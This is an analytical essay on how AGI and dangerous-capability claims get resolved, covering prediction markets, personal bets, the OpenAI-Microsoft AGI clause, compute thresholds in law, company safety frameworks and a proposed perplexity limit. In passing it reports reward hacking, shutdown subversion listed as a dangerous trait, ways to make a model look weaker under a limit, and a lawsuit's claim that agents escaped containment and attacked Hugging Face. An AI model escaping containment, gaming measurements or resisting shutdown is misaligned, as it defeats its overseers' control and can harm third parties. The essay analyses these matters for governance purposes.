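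The best argument for a yes is the clause about credible reporting, since some outlets ran headlines saying that Brockman had declared AGI. But the coverage didn't show a consensus. Axios wrote that Astra "could eventually be seen as" the arrival of AGI, and Siegler summed up Brockman's answer as "yes-ish". A no seems to me to fit the evidence that traders had better, though a yes ruling wouldn't be absurd.

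Brockman's remark probably doesn't satisfy the Kalshi contract on OpenAI either, because it begins "for me personally" and so is hard to treat as the company's own statement. There seems to be no public record that either contract paid out after the launch, or of a formal dispute over his words.

Small differences in wording could have changed this. A Manifold market from the previous year, *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?*, accepted "statements from key executives" made on release. It resolved to no on August 8, but if a market on Astra had used the same terms, Brockman's remark would have been much more likely to count. Another market, *Will OpenAI hint at [read description] or claim to have AGI*, would have counted even a hint. Its creator admitted that nobody could define a hint in advance, so he said he would judge it subjectively and not trade in the market himself.

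OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC in August 2025 that AGI was "not a super useful term". That gives the company little reason to declare formally that it has reached AGI, even if its president believes it has. Brockman's answer about the contract is also relevant. OpenAI had to be careful with the word while it had legal consequences. It can now use the word more freely, so the same claim by the same person is weaker evidence than it would have been a few years ago.

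Three days after the launch, Nvidia's Jensen Huang posted that AGI had arrived. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counts two earlier declarations by him. In March he had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI meant the ability to create a $1 billion company, but his September post didn't mention that test. Huang was not a neutral judge, because OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia chips, which he also praised.

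The table compares the statements with the contracts, supposing that each contract was open at the time.

| Statement | Contracts on OpenAI | Contract on any company |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman: "I do think we're there" | Arguable, but a personal opinion | Probably fails, because he doesn't explicitly say that OpenAI has achieved AGI |
| Brockman: "Welcome to the AGI era" | Doesn't say who created AGI, or that anyone did | Fails for the same reason |
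| Huang in March: "We've achieved AGI" | Fails, because he doesn't represent OpenAI | The verb fits, but "we" may not mean Nvidia |
| Huang in September: "AGI has arrived" | Fails for the same reason | Fails, because he was describing another company's model |

Huang's remark in March fits the strictest wording better than anything Brockman said at the launch. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, contrasted it with recent research papers that reached the opposite conclusion. A rule requiring exact words can exclude vague statements, but it can't ensure that the speaker has thought about the matter.

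Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia whom Roytburg interviewed, would look at interest rates instead. He thinks each extra percentage point of economic growth should raise real (inflation-adjusted) rates by about a point. Nobody can cause such a rise just by announcing AGI. But real rates had already risen three or four points since 2021, only partly because of spending on AI, so a bettor would have to separate AI's effect from other causes.

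### When traders dispute an outcome

If someone had proposed a yes based on Brockman's remark, holders of the UMA token could have ended up deciding the outcome. Polymarket usually lets anyone propose an answer, but ClearMarket lists the OpenAI contract as limited to approved proposers. If nobody challenges the proposed answer within two hours, it stands. If someone does, the proposal is canceled and a new one has to be submitted. If that one is also challenged, the UMA holders debate the question and then vote. Those with more tokens staked have more votes. They can choose yes, no, an even split or "too early", which leaves the contract open for another proposal.

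Voters earn rewards for siding with the majority and lose some tokens for opposing it. This encourages them to take the job seriously, but also to guess how others will vote. They may even have money in the market they are judging.

UMA voters judge a proposed outcome by the information available when someone submits it, which can delay a payout even after the answer is known. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution* describes a 2025 market on whether Andy Byron would leave his post as chief executive of the software company Astronomer. Traders proposed and disputed an outcome twice on July 18. Astronomer confirmed his resignation the next day and the price immediately rose to 100 cents, but the payout still had to wait. A premature yes proposal on AGI could cause the same delay. If OpenAI formally declared AGI while a vote about Brockman's remark was under way, the voters would still have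 to rule on the remark.

Traders in a much larger 2025 market also disagreed about the meaning of one ordinary word. They bet more than $200 million on whether Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit before July. He went to a NATO summit in a black jacket and trousers that many news outlets called a suit. Others disagreed, the argument ran into July, and UMA holders voted no. That market relied on a consensus of credible reporting, as the OpenAI contract does. Reporters and traders are unlikely to agree more easily on what "announces" means, let alone "artificial general intelligence".

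A vote can also go wrong when the facts are fairly clear. In March 2025, a Polymarket market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States paid out as "yes" before there was a deal. One large token holder had reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket gave no refunds. The OpenAI contract is so small that swaying its vote would hardly repay the cost of buying that many tokens, but someone who already owned them wouldn't have that cost.

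### Five pictures and an early claim of victory

A bet between two people avoids token votes, but one of the bettors may be tempted to judge it. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, judged his own bet in 2022 and had to retract his verdict.

The bet was about whether image generators would learn to put the right objects in the right relation to each other, which DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image model at the time, often failed to do. Alexander expected this to improve soon, but a commenter called Vitor doubted it. They bet $100 on five prompts, to be tried on the best model available on June 1, 2025. One asked for a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. The others included a cat in a top hat, a llama with a bell on its tail, a fox wearing lipstick and a farmer holding a red basketball in a cathedral.

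The model would produce ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five prompts, at least one image was right in every detail. The writer Gwern Branwen, or a substitute if he declined, would settle any disagreement. If the bettors couldn't get access to the best model, they would look at its public demonstrations and pay out only if they agreed on an obvious winner.

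Allowing ten attempts made the test much easier than "right in every detail" suggests. Suppose each image has a 10% chance of being correct, independently of the others. The chance of at least one correct image in ten is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, and the chance of getting one on three or more prompts is 77%. With a single image per prompt, the same model would succeed less than 1% of the time. The terms therefore tested whether a model could occasionally get such a scene right, which is reasonable to bet on but requires much less than mastery.

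In September 2022, three months after making the bet, Alexander announced that he had won. Someone with access to Imagen, a Google model that the public couldn't use, had run the prompts for him. Google didn't allow pictures of people, so the prompts had robots in place of humans. Alexander judged that three of the five prompts had succeeded.

Readers objected to the robots, because the terms included nothing about changing the prompts, and argued over whether particular images had every detail right. The bet was about how objects relate to each other and not about drawing faces, but a robot farmer has to look like a farmer as well as a robot, so it isn't clear whether the change made the prompts easier or harder. The more serious problem was that Alexander had declared the result before Vitor agreed to it and without using the judge they had named. Alexander withdrew the claim and waited.

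In July 2025 he announced again that he had won, this time with images from OpenAI's GPT-4o that matched all five prompts, and the bet was settled in his favour. The models had improved so much that there was little left to interpret. He had been right about the direction of progress in 2022, but his evidence then fell short of his own terms. His early claim did no lasting damage because the stake was small and the deadline was almost three years away, whereas a market that had paid out in September 2022 could not have settled again on better evidence.

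### Asking when Nick Bostrom will agree

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, asked when Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier tournaments, gave median chances of 1% by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100.

Having Bostrom judge has advantages over relying on a company's announcement. He has thought about the concept for decades and doesn't sell chips or chatbots. He can also consider evidence that nobody foresaw in 2022, so the criterion can't go out of date as a test based on an Atari game or an old exam can. A developer could hardly train a model to satisfy him without making it very capable.

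The drawback is that forecasters have to predict Bostrom's standards as well as the technology. He might want to see a system do years of independent research first, or he might decide that the term AGI had become useless and refuse to apply it. He could also say in 2035 that AGI had existed since 2031, in which case a correct forecast of his statement would be four years too late for AGI's arrival. Bostrom was born in 1973 and would be 127 in 2100, so anyone who put 75% on that date was surely forecasting the arrival of AGI and treating his name as shorthand for an informed judgment.

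Kapor and Kurzweil planned for this by using an essay to guide the choice of a bettor's stand-in. A panel with named substitutes would suit the tournament better than one person, but its members would have to agree.

### Forrester applies its own definition

Forrester set its definition of AGI before judging whether AGI had arrived. In August 2025 the consultancy defined it as software that can act autonomously in pursuit of goals across domains, by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building software tools. It expected the first of four stages, "competent" AGI, between 2026 and 2030. Thirteen months later it applied the definition to Astra and declared that AGI had arrived, though only barely.

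Publishing the criteria first prevented Forrester from designing them around Astra, but it didn't settle how to apply them. Forrester says Astra built its own tools, because during the ARC-AGI-3 games it wrote software libraries that nobody had specified. It passes Astra on learning "just barely", because the model loses what it learns when the run ends. It calls collaboration the weakest of the three criteria, and at one point says Astra is over the threshold on only two of them.

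Forrester can still call this AGI because its first stage requires less than its definition does. The definition requires autonomous action across domains, while a competent AGI needs only to be effective within a specific domain under close supervision. Many people would say that such a system isn't general at all. The first stage also requires a system to carry out related tasks over days, but Forrester doesn't discuss this requirement when it scores Astra. A sceptic could reasonably conclude from the same 13-month-old text that AGI had not arrived.

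### Amending, voiding and conceding

The wording of a long bet eventually stops fitting the facts. The bettors can then agree to change the wording, cancel the bet, or accept that one of them has lost in substance.

Amending a bet early lets it continue and usually improves it. Marcus and Brundage made their task about mathematical proofs easier when neither knew whom the change would help. Christiano wrote out his terms for the Olympiad before the contest that decided the bet. Once a result is near, one side can see that a change would hurt its chances and will probably refuse.

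Traders in a public market can't negotiate this way. The 2025 contract on OpenAI had a thousand traders, and a clarification that helped those holding "Yes" would have hurt those holding "No". So the platform has to decide. Kalshi has given itself the power to modify a contract, and to determine a "fair payout" when missing data or another problem makes the outcome impossible to establish. Both powers help the exchange avoid leaving money stuck forever, but traders have to forecast how Kalshi will use them.

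Voiding a bet is roughly neutral for two friends who each take back $100, though it deprives whoever was about to win of their winnings and leaves no record of who forecast better. In a market, how the money is divided matters more. Suppose one trader bought "Yes" on AGI at 12 cents and another bought "No" at 88 cents. A refund returns both to where they started. If UMA voters choose an even split, each share pays 50 cents, so the first trader more than quadruples their money and the second loses 43% of theirs. A trader who thinks a contract is badly worded could therefore buy the cheaper side in case nobody can settle it.

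Concession is the most informative of the three, because the person who concedes gives up money or reputation they might have kept by insisting on the bet's exact terms. Barnett could have held out against Tomás B. in this way in March 2023. Because he conceded early, other people learned that someone with a reason to deny the progress now accepted it.

Settling a bet by concession also depends on the loser's honesty and on what the loser thinks the bet was about. Caplan was entitled to keep his bet going after GPT-4 got its first A. People concede a $500 bet more readily than they would a $5 million one, and in a market with a thousand anonymous traders, nobody can concede for one side.

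## Policy triggers already written in this way

Some contracts, laws and company safety policies contain policy triggers, which are rules that bring a duty, restriction or right into force when a stated finding is made about an AI system. Like a bet, a trigger depends on a sentence that states the condition to be met, but far more can be at stake than in a $500 bet. A developer usually wants its model to do well on a famous benchmark, but may prefer it to fall just short of a threshold that brings new duties.

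### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Until April 2026, the term "AGI" had legal force in the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest backer. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, the early terms gave OpenAI's board the sole authority to declare that AGI had arrived. After such a declaration, Microsoft could have kept the models it already had, but it risked losing access to all later ones. The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to build AGI on its own.

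Under these terms, the resolver was also a party to the contract and would gain from a yes. "Most", "outperform" and "economically valuable" all leave room for argument, so a board that wanted to end Microsoft's access could have read them generously.

OpenAI and Microsoft later reportedly defined AGI by a profit figure. The software developer Simon Willison, who has traced the AGI clause's history on his blog, quotes a press report about documents that OpenAI gave to investors. The documents tied AGI to systems capable of generating the maximum profits to which OpenAI's early investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, about $100 billion in total. TechRepublic instead describes profitability as a second route to the same result, alongside a declaration by the board.

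The profit figure is a poor definition of intelligence, and people mocked it as one. A company could earn $100 billion from a very popular chatbot that can't do most jobs, and the chatbot would wrongly count as AGI. It could also build AGI and earn little because rivals had built it too. The figure makes more sense as a contract term. Once the early investors had received everything they were owed, OpenAI had a decent argument that their claim on its technology should end. The figure measured whether the investors had done well enough, which an accountant can check. The weak point was the phrase "capable of generating", because it covers profits that nobody has earned yet.

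In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement to require an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). They also made less depend on the panel's decision, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. The table compares these terms with the ones that replaced them six months later.

| Right or payment | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
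|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, and exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, but not exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Sale of access to OpenAI's models for software developers | Only on Microsoft's cloud until AGI | On any company's cloud |

The October terms would also have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first.

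A panel was a clear improvement on OpenAI's board, but it could act only after OpenAI had declared AGI. If OpenAI had built AGI and kept quiet, the panel would have had nothing to verify. The announcement also didn't name the panel's members or specify what definition they would use. Willison's history includes a statement from February 2026 that the contractual definition had not changed, so the experts might have had to rule on profits.

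Microsoft (2026) announced on April 27 that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* uses the same words. Fixed dates replaced AGI as the condition for ending the payments. OpenAI had not formally declared AGI by then.

The change doesn't prove that the clause was unworkable, because the companies had other reasons to renegotiate. OpenAI wanted to sell through other clouds, for example, and Microsoft gained certainty about its income. Still, two companies with excellent lawyers and full access to the models chose fixed dates over any definition of AGI, even one applied by an expert panel. The timing was also fortunate, because five months later Brockman said of AGI that "we're there", and under the October terms the companies would have had to decide whether that counted as a declaration.

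### Counting the operations used in training

Legislators have mostly avoided defining AGI. The main thresholds in force for advanced models are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train them.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It must then test the model for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

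California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. A developer above that threshold must publish information about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state. If its annual revenue also exceeds $500 million, it must publish and follow a safety framework.

These criteria are easy to apply because a developer can work out the total number of operations before training starts. For example, 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40% of that speed, do 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second together. They reach the European threshold after about 29 days and the Californian one after about 290. The developer can check the total against the size of the model and its training data, because training a standard language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in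 the model) for each token of text. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. By this method, that comes to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

An auditor with the purchase records and computer logs could repeat the calculation without choosing a harness, hiding the test questions or judging whether an obituary is engaging. But a regulator cares about what the model can do, and the calculated total has become a less reliable indicator of that.

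A fixed threshold for training computation can come to exclude models as capable as the ones it was written to cover, because developers keep finding more efficient training methods. If these methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations by using 10²⁵ about two years later.

A model can also do more of its computing after training, which a threshold on training compute doesn't count. Astra's training compute was the same at every reasoning setting on ARC-AGI-3, but its score in the standard harness more than tripled from the low setting to the highest. A regulator worried about misuse would want to know about the higher score.

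Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws in several countries assumed developers would get more capable models by scaling up pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. By then companies were turning to models that reason at length when used. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes the same shift. Much of the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from increasing pretraining a millionfold, but OpenAI then increased it only another tenfold for GPT-4.5, which it soon retired. Developers moved instead to reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good answers.

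Caputo's paper also reported growing evidence that gains from pretraining were stalling. OpenAI's pretraining results improved quickly in 2026, which undercuts that claim. The warning about the laws still holds, because developers now have several ways to make a model more capable, and the size of the training run reflects some of them much better than others.

It has also become less clear which operations to count. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that developers now spend heavily on generating synthetic training text and on methods such as distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. Regulatory counts often leave this computing out. The criticism applies more to the 2023 US executive order, since revoked, than to the AI Act, whose recitals say the total should include generating synthetic data. But distillation is hard to account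 for even in a broad count. A small model can gain much of the ability of a teacher model that took 100 times as much computing to train, and it isn't clear how much of the teacher's total should count towards the student's.

Neither law relies entirely on the number of operations. A developer can argue to the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model that hasn't crossed it. The Commission can also change the threshold. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027, though it can only recommend changes. These provisions make the thresholds far more durable than a bet's terms. If a model is caught by mistake, its developer faces some paperwork and testing. A crude count of operations would be much harder to defend if crossing the threshold meant a ban.

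### Capability thresholds in company safety frameworks

In their safety frameworks, several AI companies have tried to describe dangerous capabilities directly and in advance, and they promise stronger safeguards for any model that has them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that can help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

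This is much closer to what people worry about than a count of operations, but nobody can test it directly, because a company can't ask volunteers to build a weapon. The Forum describes a substitute in which novices attempt a harmless simulation of the key steps, some with the model and some without. The difference in their success rates shows how much the model helps, but somebody still has to decide how large a difference is too large.

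Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy required a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. In a small trial of planning how to acquire a biological weapon, people using Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as people with only the internet. Anthropic said it had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it could not clearly rule this out as it had for every earlier model. It therefore released the model with the ASL-3 safeguards, which included better protection against theft of the model and filters that block dangerous questions about weapons.

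Most bets on AGI resolve to no unless someone proves otherwise. Anthropic reversed this default for Opus 4, so an unresolved question had the same effect as a yes. The reversal is sensible when extra filters do much less harm than missing a dangerous model. It also meant Anthropic didn't have to decide exactly what "significantly help" meant. But outsiders learned less from the decision, because they couldn't tell whether Opus 4 was just below the threshold or well past it.

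Precaution gets harder to sustain as models improve, because the next level's safeguards cost more and the tests stop working. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic said the model had saturated most of the automated tests meant to show whether it could do AI research on its own. The threshold was still in force, but to judge whether the model had reached it, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. None of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. In *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, Mowshowitz agreed with releasing the model under ASL-3 but thought the process was breaking down and couldn't be trusted to get the right answer for Opus 5.

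OpenAI reached a definite yes with GPT-6 Astra, which it found to be at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. The 2025 version of the framework gives two ways to reach that level, and either is enough:

- With tools but no human help, the model can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems, and write working attacks that use them.
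- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish.

Under that version, a company must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High, the lower level. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, because a model that can attack hardened systems might do damage before anyone outside the company has used it.

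The wording makes a yes easier to establish than a no. A few successful attacks on hardened test systems would be strong evidence that the model has the capability, although "many" requires more than one. Failed attempts, even a hundred of them, show only that the model failed in that harness, with those prompts and that budget. This may explain why one company could announce a finding and the other could say only that it couldn't rule one out.

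OpenAI both wrote the threshold and judged whether Astra had met it, much as Caplan marks the exams in his own bet. Its finding that Astra met the threshold is still fairly credible because it went against the company's interest in selling the model widely, and OpenAI did begin with a limited release, although a cynic could argue that a frightening rating is also good advertising. A company's judgment of its own model is harder to trust in a borderline case, because deciding that the model falls below the threshold lets the company sell it, and no outsider has seen the evidence.

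### Limits measured by perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI suggested a trigger that would apply to every leading developer and rest on one measurement. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, taken after pretraining and before any later stage.

A model reads text it has never seen and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next token. Suppose it gave three successive tokens in the text probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. The negative natural logarithms of these are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. Their average, 0.77, is the model's loss, also called its log-perplexity. Perplexity is *e* raised to that power, here 2.15, which means the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens. Lower is better,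 and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives some of OpenAI's scores. The third column of the table shows each score converted to the average probability (geometric mean) that the model gave the right token.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Probability given to the right token | What OpenAI associates with it |
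|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5, released in 2022 |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Models begin to resolve open mathematical problems |
| 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | 50% to 51% | Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities |

Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. The proposal therefore needs two resolution criteria, one for stopping and one for starting again, and only the first has an obvious numerical measure. A "successor" could mean anything from a minor upgrade to a scientific breakthrough.

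Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman signed OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which called more broadly for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need safeguards in place before each step up in capability.

Perplexity avoids some faults of benchmarks. It has no ceiling in the range that matters now, and it doesn't depend on a harness or a prompt. OpenAI measures it on its own unpublished code, which it keeps out of training, so contamination should be rare. But because the code is private, outsiders can't check the score, and other companies can't compare theirs with it.

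The score also depends on how a company cuts text into tokens. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its loss per token is lower. Suppose two equally good models read the same passage and each has a total loss of 760. If one model's tokenizer cuts the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's cuts it into 1,300, the first scores 0.76, while the second scores 0.58 and appears to be far past the window that worries Pachocki. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think that a third party could fairly easily make a shared dataset for all the leading companies, which would also deal with the private code.

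A more basic objection is that perplexity leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. In that time models learned to reason at length and became much more useful. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 would have applied to GPT-4.5, whose pretraining was unusually good, but not to the reasoning models that did more to change what AI could do.

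Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much progress a limit would miss. The study uses 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicts each model's score on a general capability index from its release date and its perplexity, adjusted for differences in tokens. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. So about 52% of the progress would have continued under the limit (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%).

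If that holds for the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at best halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, and the effect might well be smaller. The models in the study came from companies that were free to improve pretraining. Under a limit, those companies would move their researchers and computers to the other methods, and the 52% would probably rise.

Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. For example, Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly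 the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. By Ivanov's figure for open models, 22 points is more than a year and a half of progress.

Kaplan also worried that such a limit would give developers a reason to push reinforcement learning harder, which in his view "may be a more dangerous path", since a model can learn to get rewards in ways its developer didn't intend. His other worry was that developers could spend the delay finding better pretraining methods and use them all at once when the limit rose. Larsen and his colleagues call this stored-up progress an overhang. They would like to restrict research on pretraining methods as well, but they think the limit would be worth having even without that restriction, because most ways of slowing AI create some overhang.

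Developers could easily game a perplexity limit by making a model look worse than it is, the opposite of how they normally game benchmarks. Larsen and his colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to something that does occur, but it could still be extremely capable. A subtler method would be to train a model to reserve 10% of its probability at every step for a meaningless token, which users could ignore without losing anything. This would add 0.105 to the model's loss, enough to turn 0.65 into a harmless-looking 0.755.

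An auditor who could inspect the model would catch either trick. A training change that raised the model's perplexity but also had a respectable scientific purpose would be harder to judge. Someone would have to decide whether it was gaming, and Pachocki's essay doesn't say who. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan's reply suggests independent testers and outside evaluators who work inside the companies.

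Nobody knows what a given score will mean, either. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. Pachocki, who chose the window between 0.70 and 0.68 by extrapolating from recent progress, says he doesn't know what to expect within it. Extrapolation is a reasonable way to decide when to stop and look, but it makes false yeses and false nos almost impossible to identify beforehand.

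Choosing the window is urgent if recent trends continue. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. The second line is based on only a few models, and Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects the graph's shape is partly a measurement artifact. OpenAI's set of test code is also small. But if the faster rate is roughly right, the companies could pass the proposed limit before they have agreed on how to measure it.

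### Superintelligence in a criminal statute

Of these policy triggers, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, has the loosest wording and would have the heaviest consequences. The sponsors' summary gives two definitions of the systems the bill would prohibit. One covers any system that shows, or could easily be modified to show, capabilities that "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The other covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

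A new federal agency would enforce the ban and supervise the destruction of prohibited systems. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill was unlikely to pass Congress, and it has not become law.

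The first definition is broader than Cappelletti's description of the banned system as one that "exceeds human cognitive ability", which is what most people mean by superintelligence. The summary's wording is "match or exceed", and a system that matches people across a broad range of tasks is closer to the usual meaning of AGI. Forrester and Jensen Huang have both said that AGI already exists, so a prosecutor could quote them, and a defence lawyer could quote Marcus in reply. The text doesn't specify which humans a system has to match or how many tasks make a broad range, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids.

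The second definition would be even harder to apply, since nobody can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity. The agency would have to infer that from lesser abilities. "Undermining" a government is also much easier than overthrowing one, and a system that writes persuasive propaganda might qualify under a loose reading.

The bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, presumably to make developers stop before superintelligence exists. That fixes a weakness in the main definitions, because a ban that takes effect only once a system can overpower its makers may come too late. Precursors are also easier to observe than superintelligence itself. The sponsors' summary has a related list of dangerous capabilities that the agency would require developers to remove, such as subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks.

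Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has the precursor traits, by the sponsors' own account. The events of the summer support this objection for at least one of the capabilities in the summary. According to California's lawsuit against OpenAI, hundreds of the company's agents escaped containment in July and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face for more than two days.

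Supporters of the bill could accept the objection and say that it proves their point. If systems with these traits are dangerous and already exist, Congress is late, and the bill would in any case pause advanced AI development until the new agency had written its rules. That position is coherent, but it turns the precursor list from an early warning into a ban on some current products. A forecasting platform would reject a question whose answer was already yes on the day it opened. The problem is more serious for a criminal law, because developers would need to know from the first day whether they were breaking it and which changes to their existing systems would bring them into compliance.

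## Writing a policy trigger with these lessons

A policy trigger needs many of the same parts as a bet, including a defined system, a test and a resolver, but it has to meet stricter standards.

A policy trigger that takes effect two years late has failed, because people have used the model without safeguards in the meantime. The same delay would harm nobody in Kapor and Kurzweil's bet, if the judges met in December 2029 and concluded that a machine could have passed in 2027. Good evidence can also take longer to gather than the next model takes to build. Anthropic (2026) supported a large laboratory trial on biological risks, and says that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

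The tested party may also control the evidence. Christiano and Yudkowsky had no influence over the Olympiad models, but a developer decides which version of its model to test and how hard to try, and it will lose money if the result is yes. Holden Karnofsky (2026), who works on Anthropic's safety policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's models fell short of the next thresholds. If Anthropic had found that a model crossed one, its own policy would have required it to slow down or pause alone. Karnofsky doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls.

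Finally, the loser of a bet pays an agreed sum, but most of the harm from a trigger's mistakes can fall on people who never agreed to the risk. A false yes burdens a developer with safeguards its model didn't need, while a false no can do far more harm. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, looked for capabilities that might, without safeguards, lead to a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion.

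In one way a trigger is easier to agree on than a bet. Most published work on the subject concerns if-then commitments. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), also by Karnofsky, gives their standard form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if necessary. Two people can bet on a date only if they disagree about it, but they can both support an if-then commitment without settling that disagreement, since the one who expects the capability in 2060 thinks the commitment will require little more than some testing. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) makes a similar point, that such commitments fix who acts and how without requiring anyone to predict when.

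### How sure to be before acting

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a probability *p* that a model has reached the level in question. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. If the regulator acts, the expected cost of being wrong is (1 − *p*) × F. If it doesn't act, the expected cost is *p* × M. Acting is the cheaper choice when *p* × M is larger than (1 − *p*) × F, which rearranges to:

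*p* > F/(F + M)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the regulator should act when the probability that AGI has arrived is above 50%. That threshold falls to 10% if a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm.

M is the damage that the safeguards would have prevented minus what they would have cost, not all the damage that a dangerous model might do. Less effective safeguards therefore need a higher probability to justify them, and each possible response has its own threshold. The figures in this table are invented.

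| Response | Cost if not needed (F) | Damage it would prevent | Cost of a miss (M) | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report to the regulator | $1 million | $50 million | $49 million | 2% |
| Tighter security and outside monitoring | $100 million | $1 billion | $900 million | 10% |
| Six-month pause in development | $2 billion | $5 billion | $3 billion | 40% |

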